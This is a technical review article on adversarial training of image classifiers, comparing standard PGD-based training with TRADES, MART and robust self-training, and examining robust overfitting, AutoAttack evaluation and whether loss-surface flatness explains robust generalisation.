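# Does loss-surface flatness explain robust generalisation in adversarial training?

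## Adversarial training and the gap between training and test robustness

Adversarial training helps neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, resist inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. An attack algorithm searches for a damaging, slightly altered version of each training image, and the network trains on that version instead of the original. The method works far better on the training images than on new ones. Researchers have proposed many modifications of the method that raise robustness on new images, but they disagree about why these work.

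### Adversarial examples

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given a distance measure, a budget $\epsilon$ and an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example for $x$ is any valid image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier labels differently.

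Most experiments on adversarial training use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The usual perturbation budget allows each colour value of each pixel, a whole number from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8. Papers write this as 8/255 because they rescale the values to between 0 and 1, and they call it an $\ell_\infty$ bound because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest entry. A shift of about 3% of the range is hard to see, but on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, it reduces the accuracy of the reference network without adversarial training from 94.78% on unaltered test images to 0.0% under attack.

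### The training objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as a min-max problem. Write $f_w$ for a network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, standard adversarial training (AT) tries to solve

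$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the loss on image $i$ as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. If the objective came close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify a training image.

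Finding the exact inner maximum is computationally infeasible for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had used a single step, which shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that the sign of the loss gradient indicates. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues adopted, takes several smaller steps:

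$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection onto the allowed set, which under an $\ell_\infty$ bound clips each entry to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss. It starts from a random point within the budget. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. A common step size is 2/255, so four steps in the same direction take an entry from zero to its limit of 8/255, and the remaining steps allow it to change direction.

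Adversarial training uses two losses, although the formula above uses one symbol for both. The attack maximises the inner loss, and the weight update minimises the outer loss. In standard AT both are cross-entropy, but you can replace either one without changing the other. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that the weight update treats the finished perturbation as a constant, so no gradient flows back through the steps of the attack.

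This step needs justification because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which says that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at a maximiser of the inner problem yields a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions don't hold in practice, because the networks' activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the practical support is empirical. In their runs, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

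### Robust accuracy, robust loss and the gap

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder. Both depend on the attack, so they need to be reported with its name. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. It scored 87.3% on unaltered test images, 50.0% under the same attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

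Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that robust loss, the average cross-entropy on adversarial examples, does not move in step with robust error. Late in training, their network's robust loss on test images reached about 4, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give about 2.3. The network was still right far more often than chance. Most of the excess loss came from images that it misclassified with great confidence, each of which adds a large amount to the loss but counts as only one error. This matters for any explanation based on the loss surface because such an explanation describes the loss, while the field's headline results are accuracies.

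The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) gives a typical example. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with standard AT for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). It finished with 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images, a gap of 41 points. They report that the corresponding gap for ordinary training on unaltered images is always below 10 points.

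### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Most of that gap opened in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, and test robustness peaked at epoch 103. In their five-run results under PGD-20, test robustness was 52.79% at the best checkpoint and 44.44% at the last. Training robustness was only about 60% around epoch 100, so the gap was under ten points. It grew afterwards mainly because training robustness rose by more than 20 points, and to a lesser extent because test robustness fell. A method can therefore shrink the gap merely by fitting the training images less closely, and a small gap does not guarantee high test robustness.

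Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, test performance tends to keep improving even after a network has memorised its training set, so longer training had seemed to do little harm. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a larger network. Robust test error under PGD-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the later epochs reduced the network's robustness but not its ordinary accuracy.

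The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks as Rice and colleagues measured it.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

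The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train models that others had released, and the error fluctuated widely at the end of training, so the size of that last rise is uncertain.

Because of the timing of overfitting on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues tested whether the sudden cut in the learning rate caused it, using schedules that lower the rate gradually. Those runs also overfitted, and their lowest errors were all higher than the abrupt schedule's. On SVHN, where the starting rate was ten times lower, robust error began to rise before any cut. They suggest that overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted.

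Overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained networks with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and saw mild overfitting at the smallest budgets and severe overfitting at the largest. They still consider the mechanism an open problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, gains robustness much faster than older optimisers in the first 10 to 15 epochs but, in several runs, also overfits late in training.

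Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, which affects training against one-step attacks. A network with catastrophic overfitting resists the weak attack it was trained on but not PGD, even on its own training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and detecting it requires held-out images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals during training, measuring the robust accuracy of each saved copy, and keeping the best. Choosing the copy by its test score would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used those instead. A PreAct ResNet-18 selected this way had 46.9% robust test error, only slightly above the 46.7% of the copy that did best on the test set. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two standard forms of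 data augmentation. When training ran to the end, none of these methods did better than early stopping.

Early stopping complicates any comparison between training methods. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the best checkpoint of a single standard AT run scored about eight points higher than the last. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with the baseline's last one can therefore show a large improvement that comes entirely from the stopping rule.

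### Why AutoAttack is used beside PGD

The choice of attack can mislead in a similar way. Croce and Hein traced the failures of PGD to two main sources. One is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which authors must tune for each model. The other is cross-entropy itself. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that it derives from the scores. The gradient that PGD follows is then

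$$\nabla_x\,\ell = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0. Computer arithmetic can round the whole expression to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect. It doesn't change the network's decisions or its adversarial examples, but PGD stops finding them. This kind of apparent robustness is called gradient masking.

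AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

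Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. One network had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% against the logit-ratio version. The drops were much smaller for adversarially trained networks. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.42%. But variants of adversarial training often differ by only a few points, so even corrections of this size can change their ranking.

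AutoAttack remains the de facto standard for such benchmarks, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). Future defences could adapt to its fixed recipe, so the maintainers of the *RobustBench* leaderboard welcome outside evaluations with attacks tailored to a particular defence. AutoAttack is also unsuited to measuring robust loss. Stutz and colleagues point out that it stops working on an image once it finds a misclassification, whereas robust loss requires the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy. They therefore estimated robust loss with PGD and robust error with AutoAttack.

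### The competing explanations

Three variants of standard AT reportedly improve test robustness: TRADES, which changes both the attack and the training loss; MART, which puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies; and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images. Wu and colleagues observed that all three reach flatter regions of the loss surface than standard AT does, meaning that the robust loss rises less when the weights shift, and they argued that this flatness narrows the robust generalisation gap. But between them the methods also change the loss that the attack maximises, the amount of data, the softness of the training targets and how closely the network fits its training set. Any of these changes might produce the extra robustness directly, with flatness only a by-product.

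## How TRADES, MART and robust self-training change the objective

All three methods keep the min-max structure of standard AT, but they also compare two predictions of the same network. Write $p$ for its class probabilities on the clean (unaltered) image $x$, and $q$ for its class probabilities on the adversarial image $x'$. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

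which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ usually differ. Standard AT ignores $p$ altogether, since its loss is just $-\ln q_y$.

### TRADES and the bound on robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In their toy example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a region with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%.

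They split robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Both parts count mistakes, so they change in jumps and give gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore bounded them with smooth functions. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, they proved that

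$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a smooth or piecewise-smooth stand-in for counting errors, such as the logistic or hinge loss, and $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is its average on clean images. The stars mark the lowest values any classifier can reach, $\psi$ is a non-decreasing function that depends on $\phi$ (for the hinge loss it is the identity), and $\lambda$ is any positive constant. The last term bounds the boundary error from above. If some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, then $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, and the usual choices of $\phi$ are at least 1 there, so the average of the maximum is at least the share of images near the boundary.

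A companion theorem shows that, in the worst case over data distributions, the bound can't be improved by more than an arbitrarily small amount. Zhang and colleagues also measured both sides of the bound on the simple task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, and the two differed by less than 0.007.

TRADES, the training method they derived from the bound, handles any number of classes:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[-\ln p_{y_i}(x_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

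The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the largest change a perturbation can make to the prediction, and doesn't contain the label. The weight $\beta$, which appears as $1/\lambda$ in the paper, sets the balance between the two. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from 87.0% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.7% to 50.6%. Their best-known CIFAR-10 model uses $\beta=6$, and they suggest values between 1 and 10 in their official code.

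The bound doesn't strictly apply to this objective, because Zhang and colleagues dropped $\psi^{-1}$, moved from two classes to many, and let $\beta$ absorb the difference. More importantly for the robust generalisation gap, the theorem concerns errors over the whole data distribution, and they left the extension to finite training sets for future work. The theorem therefore gives a reason to minimise these two terms, but no reason to expect TRADES to lose less robustness than standard AT between training and test images. The standard AT objective is also an upper bound on robust error, but Zhang and colleagues objected that it may be loose and may fail to capture the trade-off with accuracy.

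TRADES also changes the attack, because it generates its training examples by maximising the KL term instead of cross-entropy. At the clean image the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction in which to start. TRADES therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a software library of attacks, lists this version beside standard PGD, whose uniform starting noise ranges over the whole budget (about 0.031 on the same scale). TRADES starts much closer to the clean image, but its first step is still full length because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

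The direction of the divergence often causes confusion. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES paper uses the adversarial prediction as the label, whereas the released code uses the clean prediction. The formula above follows the code, as do MART and Carmon and colleagues' own method. Zhang and colleagues say that either order is acceptable, but they give different gradients.

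### MART and misclassified images

Only a correctly classified image can have an adversarial example, but adversarial training also perturbs training images that the network already misclassifies. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether correctly classified and misclassified images affect robustness differently.

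"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples", which introduced MART, first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The paper then retrained the network, treating either the misclassified 13% or an equally large set of correctly classified images differently, and measured test robustness under PGD-20.

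- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness. Doing the same with the correctly classified set reduced it only slightly.
- Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but on the correctly classified set it tended to lower robustness.
- Adding a KL term to the training loss on the misclassified images raised robustness considerably. On the correctly classified set it helped less.

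Wang and colleagues concluded that the training loss on misclassified images matters more than how strongly the attack perturbs them. Their experiment compares images that one network misclassified with an equal number that it classified correctly. The misclassified images are probably also harder in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misclassification. It still provides the rationale for MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training).

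They started with a count of errors. A correctly classified image costs one if the attack changes its label. A misclassified image costs one if the adversarial prediction is wrong, plus one more if it differs from the clean prediction. The extra cost rewards stability on images where the correct label may be too hard to learn. For correctly classified images it would add nothing new, because there a changed prediction and a wrong prediction are the same event. Replacing each count with a differentiable loss gives

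$$\ell_{\mathrm{MART}}=\underbrace{-\ln q_y-\ln\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}q_k\big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}}+\lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the standard AT loss. The second is a margin term, which grows when the network assigns high probability to a single wrong class. Wang and colleagues call the sum of these two terms boosted cross-entropy. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1-p_y$, the probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the clean image. This factor replaces a hard division into correctly and incorrectly classified images. It is 0.01 for an image classified correctly with 99% confidence and 0.9 for one whose correct class gets 10%. The constant $\lambda$, unrelated to the one in the TRADES bound, was 5 in the main experiments and 6 in the component tests.

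Unlike TRADES, MART has no cross-entropy term on clean images, and it generates adversarial examples with the same cross-entropy attack as standard AT. In Wang and colleagues' component tests, robustness fell when they removed the KL term, removed its weight, or replaced boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. The KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80, whereas the weight helped throughout training. When they applied boosted cross-entropy to clean images instead of adversarial ones, the network overfitted severely late in training. MART's benefit therefore can't be attributed solely to its emphasis on misclassified images.

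### Robust self-training and the need for more data

Robust self-training has a different motivation, namely that robustness may require more training images than accuracy does. Carmon and colleagues studied this in a model that Schmidt and colleagues had introduced, in which each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. They scaled the model so that $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for a simple averaging rule to reach an ordinary error of at most one third. The same rule reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% with

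$$4\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\ \cdot n_0$$

labelled examples. If $d$ is a million times $n_0$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, for instance, this is $1{,}000\,n_0$. No other learning rule can avoid the problem, because below a threshold that grows in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor, every rule's expected robust error is close to that of guessing.

Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled examples can fill the gap. Their procedure trains a rough classifier on the $n_0$ labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trains on these pseudo-labels. It also reaches a robust error of at most 0.1%, given 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the fully supervised rule needs labelled ones. Many of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but more are right, so the average over many examples still points towards the true difference between the classes while the random noise cancels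 out.

The theorem covers only a linear classifier on Gaussian data, so it can't establish that the same thing happens with photographs. For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues argued more generally that a robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. Where a label does help, an ordinary network can supply a fairly accurate one.

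Their method for neural networks has two stages. The first trains a network on the labelled images without any attack and uses it to assign a single class $\tilde y_j$ to each unlabelled image $\tilde x_j$. The second trains a new network by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,y_i)+\omega\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j),\qquad L(x,y)=-\ln p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

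Here $L$ is the TRADES loss, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the usual 50,000, using a classifier to select them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The extra images don't produce robustness by themselves. When Carmon and colleagues ran self-training on the same data without a robust loss, the network classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly and none under attack.

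A different method has the same name. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes robust self-training as a way to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. It trains a standard model on the labelled data and has the robust model imitate that standard model's outputs on unlabelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues give a TRADES version of this estimator in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). On unlabelled images, its KL term compares the adversarial prediction with the output of the separate standard model:

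$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\tilde x')\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{std}}(\tilde x)\big).$$

In Carmon and colleagues' method, the standard model provides only a class label, and the KL term compares the robust network's predictions on clean and adversarial inputs. The clean prediction can therefore move towards the adversarial one during training, whereas the standard model's output is fixed. The KL divergence is also taken in the opposite direction from the other estimator's. The claim that robust self-training reaches flatter regions is about Carmon and colleagues' method, so results for the other estimator aren't direct evidence for or against it.

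### The losses on one image

Suppose that there are three classes, that class 1 is correct, and that the network's probabilities are $p=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ on the clean image and $q=(0.4,0.5,0.1)$ on the adversarial one. The attack has changed the predicted class from 1 to 2. The KL divergence from clean to adversarial is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx0.208.$$

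In the opposite direction it would be 0.234. The three training losses are as follows.

| Method | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | $-\ln 0.4$ | 0.916 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | $-\ln 0.7+6\times0.208$ | 1.61 |
| MART, $\lambda=5$ | $-\ln 0.4-\ln(1-0.5)+5\times0.3\times0.208$ | 1.92 |

With $\lambda=6$, the MART loss would be 1.98. Each loss is on its own scale, so these totals don't rank the methods. In TRADES, more than three quarters of the loss comes from the disagreement between the two predictions. In MART, the KL term contributes only 0.31, because the factor of 0.3 reduces its weight from 5 to 1.5.

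If this image is labelled, Carmon and colleagues' method gives it the same loss as TRADES. If it is unlabelled and the first network gives it the wrong pseudo-label, class 2, the cross-entropy term rises from 0.36 to 1.61, but the KL term stays at 1.25 because it does not depend on the label.

With $\beta=1$, the TRADES loss would be 0.565, which is lower than the AT loss. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, prove that this always holds for two classes when the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. They argue that splitting the AT loss in this way makes it easier to optimise, and that this is why TRADES can use a larger $\beta$. But the inequality doesn't extend to the weights used in practice. With $\beta=6$, TRADES has the higher loss in this example, so the result doesn't show that TRADES is easier to optimise at that setting.

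### The label as target and the clean prediction as target

The gradients show how the methods differ more clearly than the totals do. Let $z'$ be the logits on the adversarial image, so that $\ln q_k=z'_k-\ln\sum_m e^{z'_m}$. For any fixed target distribution $t$, the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z'_j}\Big(-\sum_k t_k\ln q_k\Big)=q_j-t_j.$$

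In standard AT the target is the one-hot label, which gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. In TRADES the target is $p$, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ differs from the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$ only by a quantity that doesn't depend on $z'$. Therefore

$$\nabla_{z'}\ell_{\mathrm{AT}}=q-e_y,\qquad \nabla_{z'}\ell_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\beta\,(q-p),$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot label. Gradient descent moves the logits in the opposite direction.

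In the example, the AT gradient is $(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, so training raises the logit of class 1 and lowers the other two. This gradient would vanish only if the network gave the correct class a probability of 1, which finite logits never reach. The TRADES gradient is $6\times(-0.3,\,0.3,\,0)=(-1.8,\,1.8,\,0)$. It is zero for class 3 because both predictions give that class 10%, and it would vanish entirely if the adversarial prediction matched the clean one, $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$. The clean prediction therefore acts as a soft target, one that spreads probability over several classes. With $\beta=6$, the gradient on the first two logits is still larger in magnitude than in standard AT.

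MART uses both the label and the clean prediction as targets. Its boosted cross-entropy contributes $(-1.0,\,1.0,\,0)$ to the gradient and its KL term contributes $(-0.45,\,0.45,\,0)$, so on this image most of the gradient comes from the label. The clean prediction contributes a larger share on images that the network misclassifies, because $1-p_y$ is larger for them.

The soft target in TRADES also moves, because the gradient passes through $p$ as well. If $z$ denotes the clean logits, then

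$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j}=\sum_k p_j\,p_k\Big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\Big].$$

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error. For each pair of classes, the error compares the gap between their clean logits with the gap between their adversarial logits, and weights the pair by the product of their clean probabilities. In *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the KL loss is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. The cross-entropy part trains the adversarial prediction towards the clean one, and the squared-error part trains the clean prediction towards the adversarial one.

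In the example, the KL term's gradient at the clean logits, before multiplication by $\beta$, is about $(0.25,\,-0.22,\,-0.02)$. Training on this term alone would lower the clean image's logit for the correct class, class 1. The cross-entropy term's gradient is $(-0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, which would raise that logit. The two nearly cancel for class 1 when $\beta=1$, but the KL term is much stronger when $\beta=6$. If the clean logits could move independently, one update with $\beta=6$ would make the network less confident in the correct class. In a real network all the logits depend on the same weights, so the actual change could differ. Still, the calculation shows how TRADES can directly reduce confidence and clean accuracy, without reference to the shape of the loss surface.

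Both effects are small when the network is confident and correct on the clean image, because the soft target is then almost the same as the one-hot label and the products $p_jp_k$ are close to zero. TRADES therefore differs most from standard AT on images where the clean prediction is uncertain or wrong.

### What a comparison with standard AT leaves open

Changing the attack has its largest effect on misclassified images. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.2,0.7,0.1)$ although class 1 is correct, and the attack can reach either $(0.1,0.8,0.1)$ or $(0.5,0.4,0.1)$. The cross-entropy attack produces the first, which makes the correct class less likely. The KL attack produces the second because it changes the prediction more (a divergence of 0.208 against 0.045), even though the network now classifies the image correctly. The two attacks can therefore produce different training images even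 if the training loss is the same.

The table sets out what each method changes. "Clean" and "adversarial" refer to the image on which the network makes the prediction.

| Method | Inner loss (attack) | Starting noise | Outer loss (training) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | Cross-entropy | Uniform within $\pm\epsilon$ | Cross-entropy, adversarial | Labelled |
| TRADES | KL, clean to adversarial | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 | Cross-entropy, clean, plus $\beta\,\times$ KL | Labelled |
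| MART | Cross-entropy | Uniform within $\pm\epsilon$ | Boosted cross-entropy, adversarial, plus $\lambda(1-p_y)\,\times$ KL | Labelled |
| Robust self-training (Carmon and colleagues) | As TRADES | As TRADES | As TRADES | Labelled plus pseudo-labelled |

TRADES differs from standard AT in the inner loss, the starting noise and the outer loss. If it generalises better, any of these differences or a combination of them could be the cause. Separating their effects requires at least two more experiments, one that trains with the TRADES loss on examples from a cross-entropy attack and one that trains with the AT loss on examples from a KL attack. Such mixtures are mathematically possible, and an earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, already combined a cross-entropy attack with a penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial logits.

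MART is more informative about the attack because it uses the same inner loss and starting noise as standard AT. If the other training settings are equal, any advantage over AT must start with the outer loss, which changes the network and therefore the examples that later attacks find. Wang and colleagues also tried the KL attack within MART and saw no benefit. This is evidence against the attack as a general explanation, but the attack could still matter in TRADES, which has a different training loss.

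Robust self-training makes all the changes that TRADES makes and uses eleven times as many training images. Comparing it with standard AT therefore can't separate the effect of the extra images from that of the loss. TRADES trained only on the labelled images is a better control, but Carmon and colleagues compared their Wide ResNet-28-10 with the released TRADES model, a Wide ResNet-34-10, so the architecture differs as well as the data.

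## How large the gains are under early stopping and strong attacks

Routine training settings can change robust accuracy by several points, as can the stopping rule and the test attack. The choice between standard AT and TRADES usually changes it by less, so the size of each method's gain depends heavily on how researchers make the comparison.

### The dispute over early stopping

Rice and colleagues claimed that standard AT with early stopping matches virtually all the newer training algorithms, including TRADES. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code already stops early, lowering the learning rate at epoch 75 and ending training one epoch later. Mądry and colleagues had no early-stopping rule, so comparisons with their results compared an early-stopped TRADES network with an AT network that had probably overfitted. When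 Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code for a full schedule, the network's robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

They then stopped AT early as well and attacked it with the PGD-20 settings from the TRADES paper. AT had 42.3% robust error, against a reported 43.4% for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger PGD attack, robust error was 43.2% for AT and 45.0% for TRADES.

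Gowal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after training AT, TRADES and MART in a common set-up. They trained each network, a Wide ResNet-28-10 with about 36 million weights, on PGD-10 examples for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold halfway and three quarters of the way through. During training they measured accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images and kept the best checkpoint. For the final score they attacked the full test set with the two adaptive versions of PGD from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. This combination is about as strong as AutoAttack. One model's accuracy was 53.38% under the combination and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

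In a second set of runs, half of every batch came from the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images that Carmon and colleagues had collected.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra images | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.85% | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 90.93% | 58.41 ± 0.25% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

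TRADES gained about one point of robust accuracy in both settings and lost two to three points of clean accuracy. MART gained as much as TRADES when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but did no better than AT when trained with the extra images.

The AT figures are means of ten runs. For TRADES and MART, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images, which slightly favours these methods. If their scores vary between runs as much as AT's do, this selection adds at most about 0.13 points on average, too little to explain a gain of 1.1 points. Still, simple adjustments to AT produce similar gains. Averaging the weights during training added 1.41 points, and training with perturbations of up to 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 added 1.01.

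The extra images added 7.6 points to AT and 7.5 to TRADES. TRADES with these images, which is essentially Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, scored 8.65 points higher than standard AT without them. Only about one of those points comes from replacing the AT objective with the TRADES objective. The rest may not come purely from the extra data, because the runs that used it also had larger batches and processed about twice as many images in total.

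### Weight decay as a source of the disagreement

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. The TRADES code sets it to 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues tried both values with both methods on a Wide ResNet-34-10 and selected each network's checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10.

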